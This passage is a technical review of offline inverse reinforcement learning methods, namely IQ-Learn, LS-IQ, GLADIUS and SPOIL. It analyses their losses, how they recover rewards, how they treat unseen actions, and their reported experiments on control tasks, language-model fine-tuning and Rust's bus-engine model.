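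$$\min_{Q}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{d^{E}}\big[V(s) - Q(s,a)\big] + \frac{1}{4\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_{d^{E}}\Big[\big(Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')]\big)^2\Big].$$

For a softmax policy, $V(s) - Q(s,a)$ is $-\log\pi(a\mid s)$, so the first term is the behaviour cloning loss. The bracket in the second term is the inferred reward, so that term penalises its square on expert data.

Kang shows that the likelihood term cannot distinguish among the many rewards that explain the same behaviour. The squared term determines which one is learned, and it pushes rewards on expert data to be small whether or not the true rewards were small.

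The two-state world from the previous section shows the effect. Suppose the data contain both of B's actions in exactly the expert's proportions and the learner stores its Q-values in a table.

| | True | IQ-Learn, very large α | IQ-Learn, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward of "go" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward of "stop" | 1 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Reward of "leap" | −3 | −3.93 | −3.00 |
| Probability of leaping | 1.8% | 1.8% | 4.5% |

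With a very light penalty, the reward gap between stopping and leaping is correct at 4, but both rewards are too low by 0.93 because the squared term pushes the average reward in B toward zero. At $\alpha = 1$, the penalty also narrows the gap, and the policy leaps more than twice as often as the expert, but none of these errors comes from missing data.

If the leaps are removed from the data, the loss approaches its lowest possible value, zero, when the Q-values of "go" and "stop" are zero and the Q-value of "leap" falls towards minus infinity. All the demonstrated actions then have an inferred reward of zero. The same solution exists for any dataset where no state appears with two different actions, which is normal when states are continuous. A sufficiently flexible learner could give every demonstrated action a reward of zero and every other action an enormous negative one. The inferred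 reward is useful only because networks give similar states similar Q-values and training stops before it reaches this solution.

### CQL with zero rewards

Garg and colleagues remark that their offline loss is the CQL objective with zero rewards. The first term is already CQL's conservative penalty. With a reward of zero and a soft value for the next state, CQL's Bellman target is $\gamma V(s')$. Multiplying IQ-Learn's loss by $2\alpha$ then gives

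$$2\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{d^{E}}\big[V(s) - Q(s,a)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{d^{E}}\Big[\big(Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')]\big)^2\Big],$$

which is CQL with a penalty weight of $2\alpha$. A light penalty on rewards is therefore the same thing as a heavy conservative penalty.

The formulas match, but their terms serve different purposes. CQL fits the Q-function to recorded rewards and adds the conservative penalty to deliberately bias it against overestimating actions. In IQ-Learn, the conservative penalty is what fits the Q-function to the demonstrations, and the Bellman term expresses a preference for small rewards. CQL's main theorem bounds the policy's estimated value by its true value under a known reward. IQ-Learn defines the reward from the Q-function and so has no known reward to compare against, which means the theorem gives no guarantee about the reward it infers.

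Adding a further CQL penalty on the same expert data would therefore achieve very little, because the extra penalty is another copy of the likelihood term and its only effect, after rescaling, is a larger $\alpha$. Applying the penalty to diverse data does change the problem. Besides adding caution, it raises the Q-values of whatever actions those data contain, so it partly clones the policy that produced them, whether that policy is good or bad.

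The loss affects unseen actions differently in different states. Wherever the expert acted, the likelihood term lowers the Q-values of the alternatives, as the previous section showed. The squared term also reaches the next state, because IQ-Learn's gradient passes through $V(s')$, whereas CQL holds its target fixed during each update. For one transition with inferred reward $r$, the squared term's gradient with respect to the Q-value of an action $b$ in $s'$ is

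$$-\frac{\gamma\, r}{2\alpha}\,\pi(b\mid s').$$

If the inferred reward is negative, gradient descent lowers the Q-values in the next state, with those of the most probable actions falling fastest. This gives some protection when a recording stops on arrival in a state. In the earlier example, where the recording ended at B, initial Q-values of 3 for both actions there produced a spurious reward of −2.41 for "go". The squared term would lower both values and raise the Q-value of "go" until the reward reached zero. This corrects the overall level of the Q-values at B but doesn't help distinguish stopping from leaping, because both values fall together.

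If a state never appears in the data, either as a starting point or as a next state, neither term directly trains its Q-values. Those Q-values, and the rewards computed from them, depend on how the network extrapolates.

### What the offline experiments measured

Garg and colleagues tested the offline version on three small control tasks: balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole), swinging up a two-link pendulum (Acrobot) and landing a spacecraft (LunarLander). The expert was a trained deep Q-network. They gave each learner 1, 3, 7, 10 or 15 demonstrations, keeping every twentieth step for CartPole and Acrobot and every fifth for LunarLander. After training, they ran each policy 300 times in the simulator and repeated everything with ten random seeds.

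With a single demonstration, IQ-Learn matched the expert on Acrobot and came close on CartPole. On all three tasks tested, it did better than behaviour cloning and three more elaborate offline methods, EDM, AVRIL and ValueDICE. These tasks have only a few discrete actions, so the learner can compute the soft value exactly and the likelihood term affects the Q-value of every alternative action. The results don't cover continuous actions, where samples from the policy can miss actions with high Q-values.

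However, the thinned demonstrations test the squared term. Most kept transitions lead to a state whose action was dropped from the dataset, so the likelihood term does not apply there. Garg and colleagues trained IQ-Learn on CartPole with one demonstration. When they set the discount factor to zero, which disconnects each state from the next, training became unstable and returns fell sharply. At 0.99, training converged. IQ-Learn's advantage over behaviour cloning here seems to depend on the link between neighbouring states.

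An example in the same paper, meant to show the value of knowing the dynamics, is less relevant to fixed data. In a 100-step task, the first action leads half the time to a state that the single demonstration never visits. Behaviour cloning averaged 54 points out of 100. The online version of IQ-Learn scored 100, but it could visit the missing state and see where each action led. IQ-Learn would not learn what to do there from the offline loss.

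Two further tests in the appendix compare the offline and online versions. In one, the lander starts near the top left of the screen instead of the top centre, where the expert started. Offline IQ-Learn typically flew off the screen and behaved randomly. The online version learned to move back to the centre and then land, and averaged 250 points with ten demonstrations. In the other test, a simple arm must reach a target that moves between episodes, so a few demonstrations cover only a few targets. The expert scores about 990 on this test.

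| Demonstrations | Offline IQ-Learn | Online IQ-Learn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 105.4 | 271.3 |
| 5 | 120.1 | 485.1 |
| 10 | 210.6 | 545.0 |
| 20 | 325.0 | 734.9 |

Offline IQ-Learn used its data better than behaviour cloning, which needed 50 demonstrations to reach 325.2, but it was still far behind the version that could try actions and observe the results. For the shifted lander, Garg and colleagues also found that penalising squared rewards on the learner's own transitions as well as the expert's helped, because this makes the reward generalise beyond the expert's states.

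### The correlation of 0.99

The scores above measure the policy's performance. The main result for the reward itself is a Pearson correlation of 0.99 between IQ-Learn's inferred rewards and the true rewards on Hopper. This would be strong evidence about unseen actions if it came from offline training and covered a wide range of state-action pairs, but the appendix suggests the test was narrower.

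The Hopper reward came from ten demonstrations, and the paper trains on MuJoCo tasks only in its online setting, where the learner acts in the simulator. The correlation is between total rewards per episode, not rewards for individual state-action pairs. The paper does not state which policy produced the episodes. If the trained policy did, the episodes would contain few of the actions it had learned to avoid.

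Learned and true episode totals can also agree when the rewards at individual steps do not. Hopper gives a fixed bonus for each step the robot stays upright, so longer episodes have higher totals, and a learned reward that was positive and almost constant would reproduce much of that pattern. The paper also reports a correlation of 0.99 for CartPole, where the true reward is 1 at every step. Because that reward never varies, a correlation across individual steps would be undefined, so the 0.99 must also come from totals.

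IQ-Learn did have a higher correlation on Hopper than two other online methods. GAIL, an adversarial method, reached 0.90, and SQIL, which assigns a reward of 1 to expert transitions and 0 to the learner's own, reached 0.72. IQ-Learn's correlations were lower on other tasks than on Hopper, at 0.92 on LunarLander, 0.86 on HalfCheetah and 0.67 on the Atari game Pong.

A more demanding test is the *Simulation Study* in the documentation for econirl, a software package that estimates rewards from choices. It simulates 2,000 decision-makers for 80 periods each in a world with 21 states and three actions. IQ-Learn, with a table of Q-values and $\alpha = 1$, recovered the policy to within a total variation distance of 0.041, inside the study's limit of 0.05. It failed on the reward, with a normalised error of 0.38 against a limit of 0.1, and on the Q-values, with an error of 0.48. Unseen actions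 cannot explain these failures, because the data cover every action in every state. Such errors are expected from a loss that fits behaviour and then prefers small rewards.

With 81 states and a neural network, the reward error rose to about 1.0 and the policy also missed its target. econirl also measures how much worse the learned policy does than the best one after the environment changes. This loss was at most 0.022 in the 21-state world but reached 0.39 in the 81-state one.

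Garg and colleagues state that the recovered rewards depend on the environment's dynamics, so they can't simply be transferred to a different environment. In the two-state world, for example, the inferred rewards led to the wrong choice about going to B once the barrier blocked the leap.

### LS-IQ: limiting the rewards from below

In their code for continuous control, Garg and colleagues penalised squared rewards on a mixture of expert transitions and the policy's own, because penalising only the expert's made training unstable. Their theory did not cover this version. Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues (2023), in *LS-IQ*, worked out what the mixture does. With equal weights and a penalty strength $c$, the best reward becomes

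$$r(s,a) = \frac{1}{c}\cdot\frac{d^{E}(s,a) - d^{\pi}(s,a)}{d^{E}(s,a) + d^{\pi}(s,a)},$$

which always lies between $-1/c$ and $1/c$. An action that the policy takes and the expert never does gets a reward of exactly $-1/c$, where the original formula would send it to minus infinity. The Q-values are bounded too. With $c = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, they must lie between −100 and 100.

The formula is still undefined for an action that neither the expert nor the policy takes, because both occupancies are zero. Such an action has no effect on the loss, and the reward recovered from a network for that action can fall outside the bound on the ideal reward.

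Al-Hafez and colleagues stabilise training by clipping the Q-values in the targets to the known range, which prevents one wild estimate from spreading to other states. For expert transitions, they replace the target computed from the next state with a fixed target at the top of the range, which pulls the Q-value of every demonstrated action towards that maximum. Of the changes they tested separately, fixing the targets improved performance significantly, while two extra networks for correcting the policy update had little effect. They admit that only intuition justifies the fixed target. If every demonstrated action reaches the maximum Q-value, all of them also have the same inferred reward, which is a bigger problem for reward inference than for imitation.

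Another correction concerns actions that end the episode. IQ-Learn assigns a value of zero to the state after the end. If ordinary steps have negative rewards, ending the episode can look better than continuing, even when the ending is a crash. Al-Hafez and colleagues tested this on a task where a point must reach a green area and the episode ends if it enters a red one. The expert never entered the red area. IQ-Learn's agent could not reach the green area consistently, because the zero value did not discourage entering the red one enough. When the policy causes the episode to end, LS-IQ assigns the value of receiving the lowest reward forever, $-1/(c(1-\gamma))$, and its agent solved the task.

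On six simulated robot tasks, with 1 to 25 demonstrations, LS-IQ performed as well as or better than IQ-Learn and the other baselines. All these experiments were online. The limit on the reward of untried actions works because the policy tries them and the loss then includes them. With a fixed dataset, the learner would have to get the transitions for those actions from a dynamics model. The clipping needs no new data, so it could limit how much an unseen action inflates a target offline, although it wouldn't make the action's own value correct. *RIZE* (2025) starts from the same squared penalty on implicit rewards and makes it adaptive.

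### Inverse soft Q-learning on language models

A language model's tokens form a finite list, so the computer can evaluate the soft value exactly. Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, rewrote IQ-Learn's offline loss for this setting. For each demonstrated token it is

$$-\log\pi(a\mid s) + \lambda\big(V(s) + \log\pi(a\mid s) - \gamma V(s')\big)^2.$$

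Because $V(s) + \log\pi(a\mid s)$ equals $Q(s,a)$, the expression inside the squared bracket is again the inferred reward. Setting $\lambda$ to zero gives ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which provides a baseline for measuring what the reward penalty adds.

The starting Q-values are the pretrained model's logits, whose overall level at each position is arbitrary. Wulfmeier and colleagues point out that the initial soft values can therefore be arbitrarily wrong. The squared term has to set these levels during training.

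They fine-tuned T5 and PaLM 2 models on summarisation, grade-school mathematics and translation. On English-to-German translation, the PaLM 2 model scored 32.3 BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations, after ordinary fine-tuning. With the penalty, at seven strengths from 0.05 to 1, it scored 33.7 to 35.7. The penalty also prevented the overfitting that occurred with ordinary fine-tuning on small subsets of a summarisation dataset, and it made the T5 models' outputs more varied. Some of that variety may have the same cause as the excess leaping in the two-state example, where penalising squared rewards left a rare action with more probability than the expert gave it.

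The offline method achieved these policy gains from demonstrated tokens alone. To evaluate the reward, Wulfmeier and colleagues generated new outputs, summed the inferred rewards for each, and compared the resulting ranking with standard quality scores. For summarisation, the rank correlation was 0.64 or 0.65 on two measures and 0.41 on the third. It was 0.43 for translation and 0.17 for mathematics. Rewards from ordinary fine-tuning had correlations near zero.

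But the model behind those correlations was trained partly on text it had generated itself, with a weight of 0.1, so its training was not offline. The squared term covered that text as well. Wulfmeier and colleagues found that including this text was important for consistent correlations across tasks, particularly because the evaluation used the model's own outputs. This is the most direct evidence in the IQ-Learn literature about untried tokens. A reward learned only on demonstrated tokens was less reliable when the model wrote something else, even though the offline policy was good.

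The difference between policy and reward may be specific to language. In a small grid task, Wulfmeier and colleagues trained the learner on demonstrations without mistakes, then made 10% of its moves go wrong. When the agent could return to the demonstrated path, online IQ-Learn's success rate was more than 11% higher than the offline version's. When it could not, the difference was within the margin of error. A language model that has written a wrong token cannot return to exactly the demonstrated text, so knowing the value of a correction helps it less than it helps a walking robot.

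Li and colleagues removed the squared term altogether. Their proof that supervised fine-tuning is a form of inverse Q-learning sets the discount factor to 1 and uses no penalty on the size of the reward, which leaves only the likelihood. The level of the Q-values in each state is then completely free. They avoid having to estimate it by using the token's log-probability as the reward, which differs from the underlying reward only by a change in state values and therefore leads to the same best policy. Log-probabilities are never positive, however, so a policy trained on their sum would prefer short answers. The final reward subtracts the log-probability under a checkpoint saved halfway through fine-tuning:

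$$\hat r(s,a) = \log\pi_{\text{final}}(a\mid s) - \log\pi_{\text{halfway}}(a\mid s).$$

For a token that no demonstration contains, this reward measures how much the second half of fine-tuning changed the model's estimate for that token. If both checkpoints have the same error, it cancels and the reward is near zero, which neither penalizes the token nor indicates how good it is.

Li and colleagues then used this reward for reinforcement learning on the model's own samples, so the policy could move towards tokens the demonstrations never contained. They started from 100,000 demonstrations and four pretrained models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. The resulting models consistently beat ordinary fine-tuning on four instruction-following benchmarks. To illustrate the reward, they changed a correct pay calculation to multiply by 2.2 instead of 1.2. The reward was low at the wrong digit and changed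 little at most other tokens. It had evidently generalised to an error that was not in that demonstration, though this is a single example chosen for display.

The theory gives much weaker support for the step to unseen tokens. Li and colleagues prove that an improvement of $m$ under the inferred reward guarantees an improvement of at least $m - 2H\varepsilon$ under the true one, where $H$ is the length of the text and $\varepsilon$ is the largest reward error on any token in any context, including tokens nobody demonstrated. For a 200-token answer, an error of 0.01 on one undemonstrated token is enough to subtract 4 from the guarantee. A second theorem bounds the reward error by the difference between the policy's and the expert's occupancy measures, but it requires a strongly convex penalty on the reward, which the proof that fine-tuning is inverse Q-learning removes.

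## GLADIUS and SPOIL: two repairs without a conservative penalty

IQ-Learn inferred the wrong rewards in the two-state world even with complete data, because its squared term pulls every demonstrated reward towards zero. Two newer methods remove this pull without adding a penalty on unseen actions. GLADIUS, introduced by Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (2025), requires one known reward in every state and works out the others from it. SPOIL, introduced by Moulin, Neu and Viano in *Inverse Q-Learning Done Right* (2025), learns a policy that performs about as well as the expert without computing a reward.

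### The free level in each state

An expert's choices show the differences between Q-values within a state, but not their overall level. In state B the expert leaps on 1.8% of visits, so the Q-value of stopping must be 4 higher than that of leaping. Q-values of 1 and −3 fit, but so do 101 and 97. Raising both by 100 raises the inferred reward of "stop" by 100. It also lowers the inferred reward of "go" by 90, because the reward formula subtracts the discounted soft value of the next state, here B.

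In 2002, the economists Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar proved that if the dynamics and discount factor are known, demonstrations leave only one number per state undetermined, $\Phi(s)$.

Their anchor-action assumption supplies it. In every state $s$, the analyst already knows the reward $r(s,a_s)$ of some action $a_s$. For Rust's buses, as Kang explains, the anchor is "replace the engine", because the model includes the cost of a new engine, which therefore does not have to be inferred from the manager's choices. The anchor can differ between states.

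To see how this fixes the level, write the anchor's Q-value in two ways. The softmax policy gives $Q(s,a_s) = V(s) + \log\pi(a_s\mid s)$, and the soft Bellman equation gives $Q(s,a_s) = r(s,a_s) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')\mid s,a_s]$. Setting them equal leaves an equation for the soft value alone:

$$V(s) = r(s,a_s) - \log\pi(a_s\mid s) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\mid s,a_s\big].$$

This has the form of an ordinary equation for the value of always taking the anchor action, with $r - \log\pi$ as the reward. Because $\gamma$ is below 1, the equation has exactly one solution. The soft value then gives the anchor's Q-value, the choice frequencies give the other Q-values, and the reward formula gives the remaining rewards.

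In the two-state world, suppose the analyst knows that "go" is worth 0 and "stop" is worth 1. Stopping ends the episode, so $V(B) = 1 - \log 0.982 = 1.018$. Leaping is worth 4 less than stopping, or −3. Both values are exactly right, whereas IQ-Learn with a very light penalty underestimated both.

Kang and colleagues point out that the choice of anchor has no effect on the policy, so an analyst who needs only some reward that explains the behaviour can make up the anchor values. With a small sample, however, the choice affects the estimates. Suppose the analyst knew the reward of leaping instead, and a sample of 100 visits to B contained exactly one leap, as about 30% of such samples would. The equation then gives $V(B) = -3 - \log 0.01 = 1.605$, and the inferred reward of stopping is about 1.6 instead of 1. If the sample contained no leaps, the equation would have no finite solution. A good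 anchor is therefore an action the expert takes often.

### The two losses

GLADIUS turns these conditions into a single loss:

$$\min_Q\;\; \mathbb{E}\big[V(s) - Q(s,a)\big] + \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathbf{1}[a=a_s]\,\big(r(s,a_s) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')] - Q(s,a_s)\big)^2\Big].$$

The first term is the behaviour cloning loss. The second term applies only to records in which the expert took the anchor action. It is the square of the Bellman error, which is the known reward minus the inferred reward.

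IQ-Learn's squared term pushes the inferred reward for every demonstrated action towards zero, so it competes with the rest of the objective whenever the true rewards are not zero. GLADIUS applies its squared term only where the analyst knows the true reward. With unlimited data, the true Q-function minimises both of GLADIUS's terms, so their relative weight does not matter. Kang and colleagues prove that it is the only Q-function that does so on the states the expert can reach.

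The same argument implies that cloning is the easier problem. Any Q-function that solves the reward problem also solves the cloning problem, but one with the right differences and the wrong levels solves only the cloning problem.

### Squaring a one-sample target

The Bellman error contains an average over next states, but each record shows only one next state. Putting that single state into the formula and squaring gives the wrong loss:

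$$\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[(r + \gamma V(s') - Q)^2\big] = \big(r + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')] - Q\big)^2 + \gamma^2\,\mathrm{Var}\big(V(s')\big).$$

Suppose an action has a reward of 0 and is equally likely to lead to a state worth 0 or a state worth 10. With $\gamma = 0.9$, its correct Q-value is 4.5. The one-sample targets are 0 and 9, so the squared error averages 20.25 even when the Q-value is correct. A learner can reduce that loss by wrongly giving the two next states more similar values, and more data does not remove this incentive.

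Researchers call this the double-sampling problem because a learner with two independent next states from the same state and action could avoid it by multiplying the two errors instead of squaring one. Fixed datasets with continuous states almost never contain such pairs. IQ-Learn also squares an average over next states, so an implementation that uses one recorded next state has the same bias whenever the dynamics are random.

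GLADIUS trains a second function, $\zeta(s,a)$, to predict the average soft value of the next state, and it subtracts $\gamma^2(V(s') - \zeta(s,a))^2$ from the one-sample loss. The best $\zeta$ is the true average, so the subtracted term equals the unwanted variance. In the example, $\zeta$ is 5 and the correction is $0.81 \times 25 = 20.25$, which brings the loss back to zero. The full problem is a minimax one:

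$$\min_Q\max_\zeta\;\; \mathbb{E}\Big[V(s) - Q(s,a) + \mathbf{1}[a=a_s]\Big\{\big(r + \gamma V(s') - Q(s,a)\big)^2 - \gamma^2\big(V(s') - \zeta(s,a)\big)^2\Big\}\Big].$$

The algorithm alternates between a gradient step on $\zeta$ and a gradient step on $Q$. At the end it computes the reward as $Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\zeta(s,a)$.

GLADIUS also needs no dynamics model to predict the next state after an unseen action, because $\zeta$ directly estimates the average soft value of that next state. But there is no data to train $\zeta$ on unseen state-action pairs, so the inferred reward of an unseen action depends on extrapolated values of both $Q$ and $\zeta$.

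### The convergence theorem

The Bellman term is not convex in a network's weights, so gradient descent could stop at a bad solution. Kang and colleagues prove that GLADIUS's loss satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition for suitable linear models and, with high probability, for sufficiently wide smooth networks. Under this condition, the squared length of the gradient is at least a fixed multiple of the gap between the current loss and the lowest possible loss, so any point where the gradient vanishes is a global minimum. The root-mean-square error of the Q-function then has a statistical part that shrinks as $N^{-1/2}$ with $N$ records and an optimisation part that shrinks at best as $T^{-1/4}$ with $T$ gradient steps. The networks in the bus experiments below had two hidden layers of ten units each, so they probably do not meet the theorem's width condition.

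The theorem also averages the error over the expert's state-action distribution. If the expert takes an action once in 10,000 decisions, and that action's Q-value is off by 10 while everything else is exact, the root-mean-square error is only 0.1. GLADIUS could therefore converge quickly by this measure while its rewards for rare actions remained inaccurate.

The proof also assumes that the loss on the actual sample reaches its minimum at finite parameter values. For a network flexible enough to satisfy the theorem's other conditions, this assumption fails whenever the data don't include every action at a sampled state, because the cloning term keeps improving as a missing action's Q-value falls. Every dataset in which no state appears twice has this problem.

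### Bus engines, by mileage

The main experiment simulates Rust's buses. Mileage runs from 1 to 20. Keeping the engine costs an amount equal to the mileage, and replacing it costs 5. Keeping the engine adds 1, 2, 3 or 4 units of mileage with equal probability, and replacing it resets mileage to 1. The discount factor is 0.95. Each bus contributes 100 decisions, and a fifth of the buses are held back for testing. The table gives the average percentage error of the inferred reward on the test decisions.

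| Buses | Rust's method | ML-IRL | GLADIUS | SAmQ | IQ-Learn | Behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.62 | 3.62 | 3.44 | 4.92 | 114.13 | 80.55 |
| 250 | 1.37 | 1.10 | 0.84 | 3.65 | 112.86 | 72.04 |
| 1,000 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 1.55 | 112.98 | 72.17 |
| 5,000 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.12 | no result | 119.18 | 46.45 |

Rust's 1987 method and ML-IRL, a maximum-likelihood method, received the exact transition probabilities and the correct linear formula for the reward. GLADIUS and SAmQ, which groups similar states, received neither.

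IQ-Learn's error was above 100%, which is the error of an estimator that sets every reward to zero, and a hundredfold increase in data did not help. Kang and colleagues trace the failure to its objective. The difference in return between the expert and a policy equals an average of Bellman errors over the expert's visits, so matching returns brings only the average to zero, and an error of +2 in one place can cancel an error of −2 in another. Inverting the Q-function does not reveal such errors. IQ-Learn's loss also does not include the anchor reward, so it could not determine the right levels.

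GLADIUS's small lead over the two methods with extra information may come partly from knowing the replacement cost, since replacement is its anchor and the other two have to estimate that cost. In the 50-bus run detailed in the appendix, replacements make up 44% of the test decisions, and GLADIUS gets them almost perfectly right. On the keep decisions alone, the appendix figures imply an average error of 6.2% for GLADIUS and 3.5% for Rust's method. With 1,000 buses, the errors on keep decisions are about 0.5% for GLADIUS and 1.2% for Rust's method, so knowing the replacement cost doesn't fully explain GLADIUS's advantage there.

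Most test decisions are at low mileage, where data are plentiful. Splitting the keep decisions by mileage separates these common cases from the rarely visited state-action pairs.

| Mileage | Test keeps (50 / 1,000 buses) | True reward | GLADIUS, 50 buses | GLADIUS, 1,000 buses | Rust's method, 50 buses | Rust's method, 1,000 buses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 412 / 7,994 | −1 | −1.07 | −1.00 | −0.97 | −1.01 |
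| 3 | 43 / 1,060 | −3 | −3.11 | −2.97 | −2.90 | −3.04 |
| 5 | 8 / 274 | −5 | −4.88 | −4.97 | −4.83 | −5.06 |
| 7 | 1 / 8 | −7 | −8.41 | −6.77 | −6.76 | −7.08 |
| 10 | 0 / 0 | −10 | −13.68 | −9.36 | −9.65 | −10.12 |

GLADIUS's estimates are within a few percent of the true values at mileages where managers often keep the engine. At mileage 10, where managers almost never keep it, the estimate is 37% too low with data from 50 buses and 6% too high with data from 1,000. Kang and colleagues say that GLADIUS "struggles" with rarely seen state-action pairs, while methods that assume a linear reward extrapolate well.

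In the appendix figures for 50 buses, the inferred reward falls in a straight line from mileage 6 to 9, by 1.76 per unit. With 1,000 buses, it falls by 0.86 per unit from mileage 6 to 10. The true rate is 1. The network evidently filled the gap by continuing the slope it had at the edge of the data, as ReLU networks did in the study of distant actions. At mileage 10 in the 50-bus run, nearly all of the error came from the Q-value, which was off by 4.2, while the implied value of $\zeta$ was off by only 0.5.

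These errors barely affect predictions of what managers do now, because managers replace the engine at mileage 10. But an economist predicting what would happen if engines cost three times as much would need these rewards to be accurate, since managers would then run their buses past mileage 10.

GLADIUS's error rose as the number of irrelevant state variables grew. With 1,000 buses, it was 1.24% for two extra variables of about twenty values each, 6.07% for 20 such variables, and 11.35% for 100. Almost every test state in the largest version is new, but the network only has to learn to ignore the extra variables, and mileage mostly stays within the familiar range. SAmQ has no result beyond five variables, and IQ-Learn's error reached 321%.

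None of this is a strong test of the minimax correction. The squared term applies only to replacement, the anchor action, which always resets mileage to 1. In the basic version, the next state is therefore certain, so there is no variance to correct. An anchor action with uncertain consequences would be a better test.

### Why the theory has no unseen actions, and samples do

Unseen actions are not a problem for the identification proof because its model gives every action a positive probability in every state. In the economists' version, the private shock $\varepsilon_a$ to each action's appeal comes from a Gumbel distribution, which has no upper limit, so a large enough shock can make any action the best.

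The same distribution makes the economists' model equivalent to the entropy-regularised one. If the shocks have mean zero and unit scale, the expected maximum of $Q(s,a) + \varepsilon_a$ over actions is the log-sum-exp of the Q-values, and the probability that action $a$ attains the maximum is its softmax probability. Kang shows that substituting these results into the economists' Bellman equation gives the soft Bellman equation. A non-zero mean $\mu$ would shift every Q-value by $\gamma\mu/(1-\gamma)$ without changing any choice.

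With unlimited data, an expert of this kind would eventually try every action and reach every state that any policy could reach from the same starting states. A real sample may cover far less. At mileage 10, the true Q-values of keeping and replacing the engine differ by 7.26, so a manager keeps the engine about 7 times in 10,000. Mileage 10 accounted for only 10 of roughly 20,000 test decisions. At that rate, it would take about 28,000 buses, each observed for 100 periods, to see one manager keep an engine at mileage 10.

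When the sample contains no such case, the guarantee does not help with that action. A known replacement cost still fixes the level of the Q-values in the state and stops errors in that level from spreading into other rewards. But it does not determine how much worse keeping the engine is, so that estimate depends on how the network extrapolates, as with IQ-Learn.

### SPOIL's loss

SPOIL starts from the performance-difference lemma. Let $Q^{\pi}$ be the ordinary Q-function of a policy $\pi$, which is expected discounted reward with no entropy term, and let $V^{\pi}(s)$ be the average of $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ over the policy's actions. Let $\rho$ be a policy's expected discounted reward multiplied by $1-\gamma$, which keeps it between 0 and 1 if every reward is.

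The Bellman equation says that $r(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V^{\pi}(s')]$. Average both sides over the expert's occupancy measure, and the left side becomes the expert's return $\rho^{E}$. The values of successive states cancel along each episode, as they did in the derivation of IQ-Learn, and what remains is

$$\rho^{E} = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}[V^{\pi}(s_0)] + \mathbb{E}_{d^{E}}\big[Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)\big].$$

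The first term on the right is the policy's own return, so

$$\rho^{E} - \rho^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^{E}}\big[Q^{\pi}(s,a) - \mathbb{E}_{b\sim\pi}[Q^{\pi}(s,b)]\big].$$

The gap between the expert and the policy is therefore the difference between the Q-values of the expert's action and the policy's action under the policy's Q-function, averaged over states the expert visited.

Nobody knows $Q^{\pi}$, because nobody knows the reward. SPOIL instead considers a whole class of Q-functions and assumes that $Q^{\pi}$ is among them. For any candidate, the loss is

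$$\mathcal{L}(\pi;Q) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^{E}}\big[Q(s,a) - \mathbb{E}_{b\sim\pi}[Q(s,b)]\big].$$

If no Q-function in the class makes this loss larger than $\varepsilon$, the policy's return is within $\varepsilon$ of the expert's. The learner can estimate the loss from state-action pairs, without rewards, next states or Bellman targets, so it avoids bootstrapping and the double-sampling problem.

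The class of Q-functions needs a size limit because doubling a Q-function doubles the loss. Discounted rewards between 0 and 1 add up to at most $1/(1-\gamma)$, so Moulin and colleagues limit every Q-function to that size.

Training alternates between a critic and a policy. The critic finds whichever Q-function in the class has the largest loss against the current policy. The policy then multiplies the probability of each action by $\exp(\eta\,Q(s,a))$, where $\eta$ is a step size, and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. After $K$ rounds, the algorithm returns one of its $K$ policies at random.

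Although SPOIL has no conservative penalty, its loss lowers Q-values for unseen actions at the expert's states. When the Q-values are stored in a table, the coefficient of $Q(s,a)$ in the loss is proportional to the expert's frequency of the action minus the policy's probability of it. This is negative for an action the expert never took, so the critic assigns that action the lowest value the bound allows, $-1/(1-\gamma)$. The cloning loss has a similar effect but lowers the value without limit. When actions share features, the critic cannot set each value separately, and an unseen action's value depends on how its features resemble those of the other actions.

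### Two sample-size guarantees

The theorems concern environments in which the function class can represent the Q-function of every policy. In the simplest case, $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is always a weighted sum of $d$ known features. Moulin and colleagues prove that SPOIL's expected return is then within $5\varepsilon$ of the expert's with a number of samples on the order of

$$\frac{d}{(1-\gamma)^2\,\varepsilon^2},$$

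apart from a logarithmic factor. For a general class $\mathcal{Q}$, a gap on the order of $\varepsilon$ requires about

$$\frac{\log A\;\log\mathcal{N}(\mathcal{Q})}{(1-\gamma)^4\,\varepsilon^4}$$

samples, again apart from logarithmic factors. Here $A$ is the number of actions and $\mathcal{N}(\mathcal{Q})$ is the covering number, roughly how many distinct Q-functions the class contains at a given resolution. Halving the error takes four times as much data in the linear case and sixteen times as much in the general one.

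The general bound is worse because the final policy depends on the sum of all the critics' Q-functions so far, and the number of rounds grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$. A sum of linear functions is still a linear function with $d$ weights, so the policy stays simple, but a sum of neural networks gets more complicated with each round. The theorem also assumes that the critic solves its problem, which may be hard to do exactly in the general case.

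Neither bound depends on the number of states or on how complicated the expert is. The expert's choices may even depend on its whole history. The usual guarantees for behaviour cloning assume that the expert belongs to a known class of policies, and they require more data as that class grows.

### A large random world and three control tasks

To test this difference, Moulin and colleagues generated a random environment with 500 states, 1,000 actions and 7 features that satisfy SPOIL's linear assumption exactly. Even a large dataset leaves most of the 500,000 state-action pairs unseen, but seven weights determine all their values. The two experts were a softmax policy with seven weights and a three-layer neural network trained to imitate that policy.

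SPOIL performed well with both experts. Behaviour cloning did much worse when it had to learn within the neural-network class, although that class contained the expert. The cloned network gave almost all of its probability to the recorded actions, so insufficient training was not the cause. With 1,000 actions and an expert that varies its choices, a fit that close probably means the network memorised the sample. Moulin and colleagues designed this environment to be simple and the policy class to be complicated. They acknowledge that the reverse is common, and cloning should do better then.

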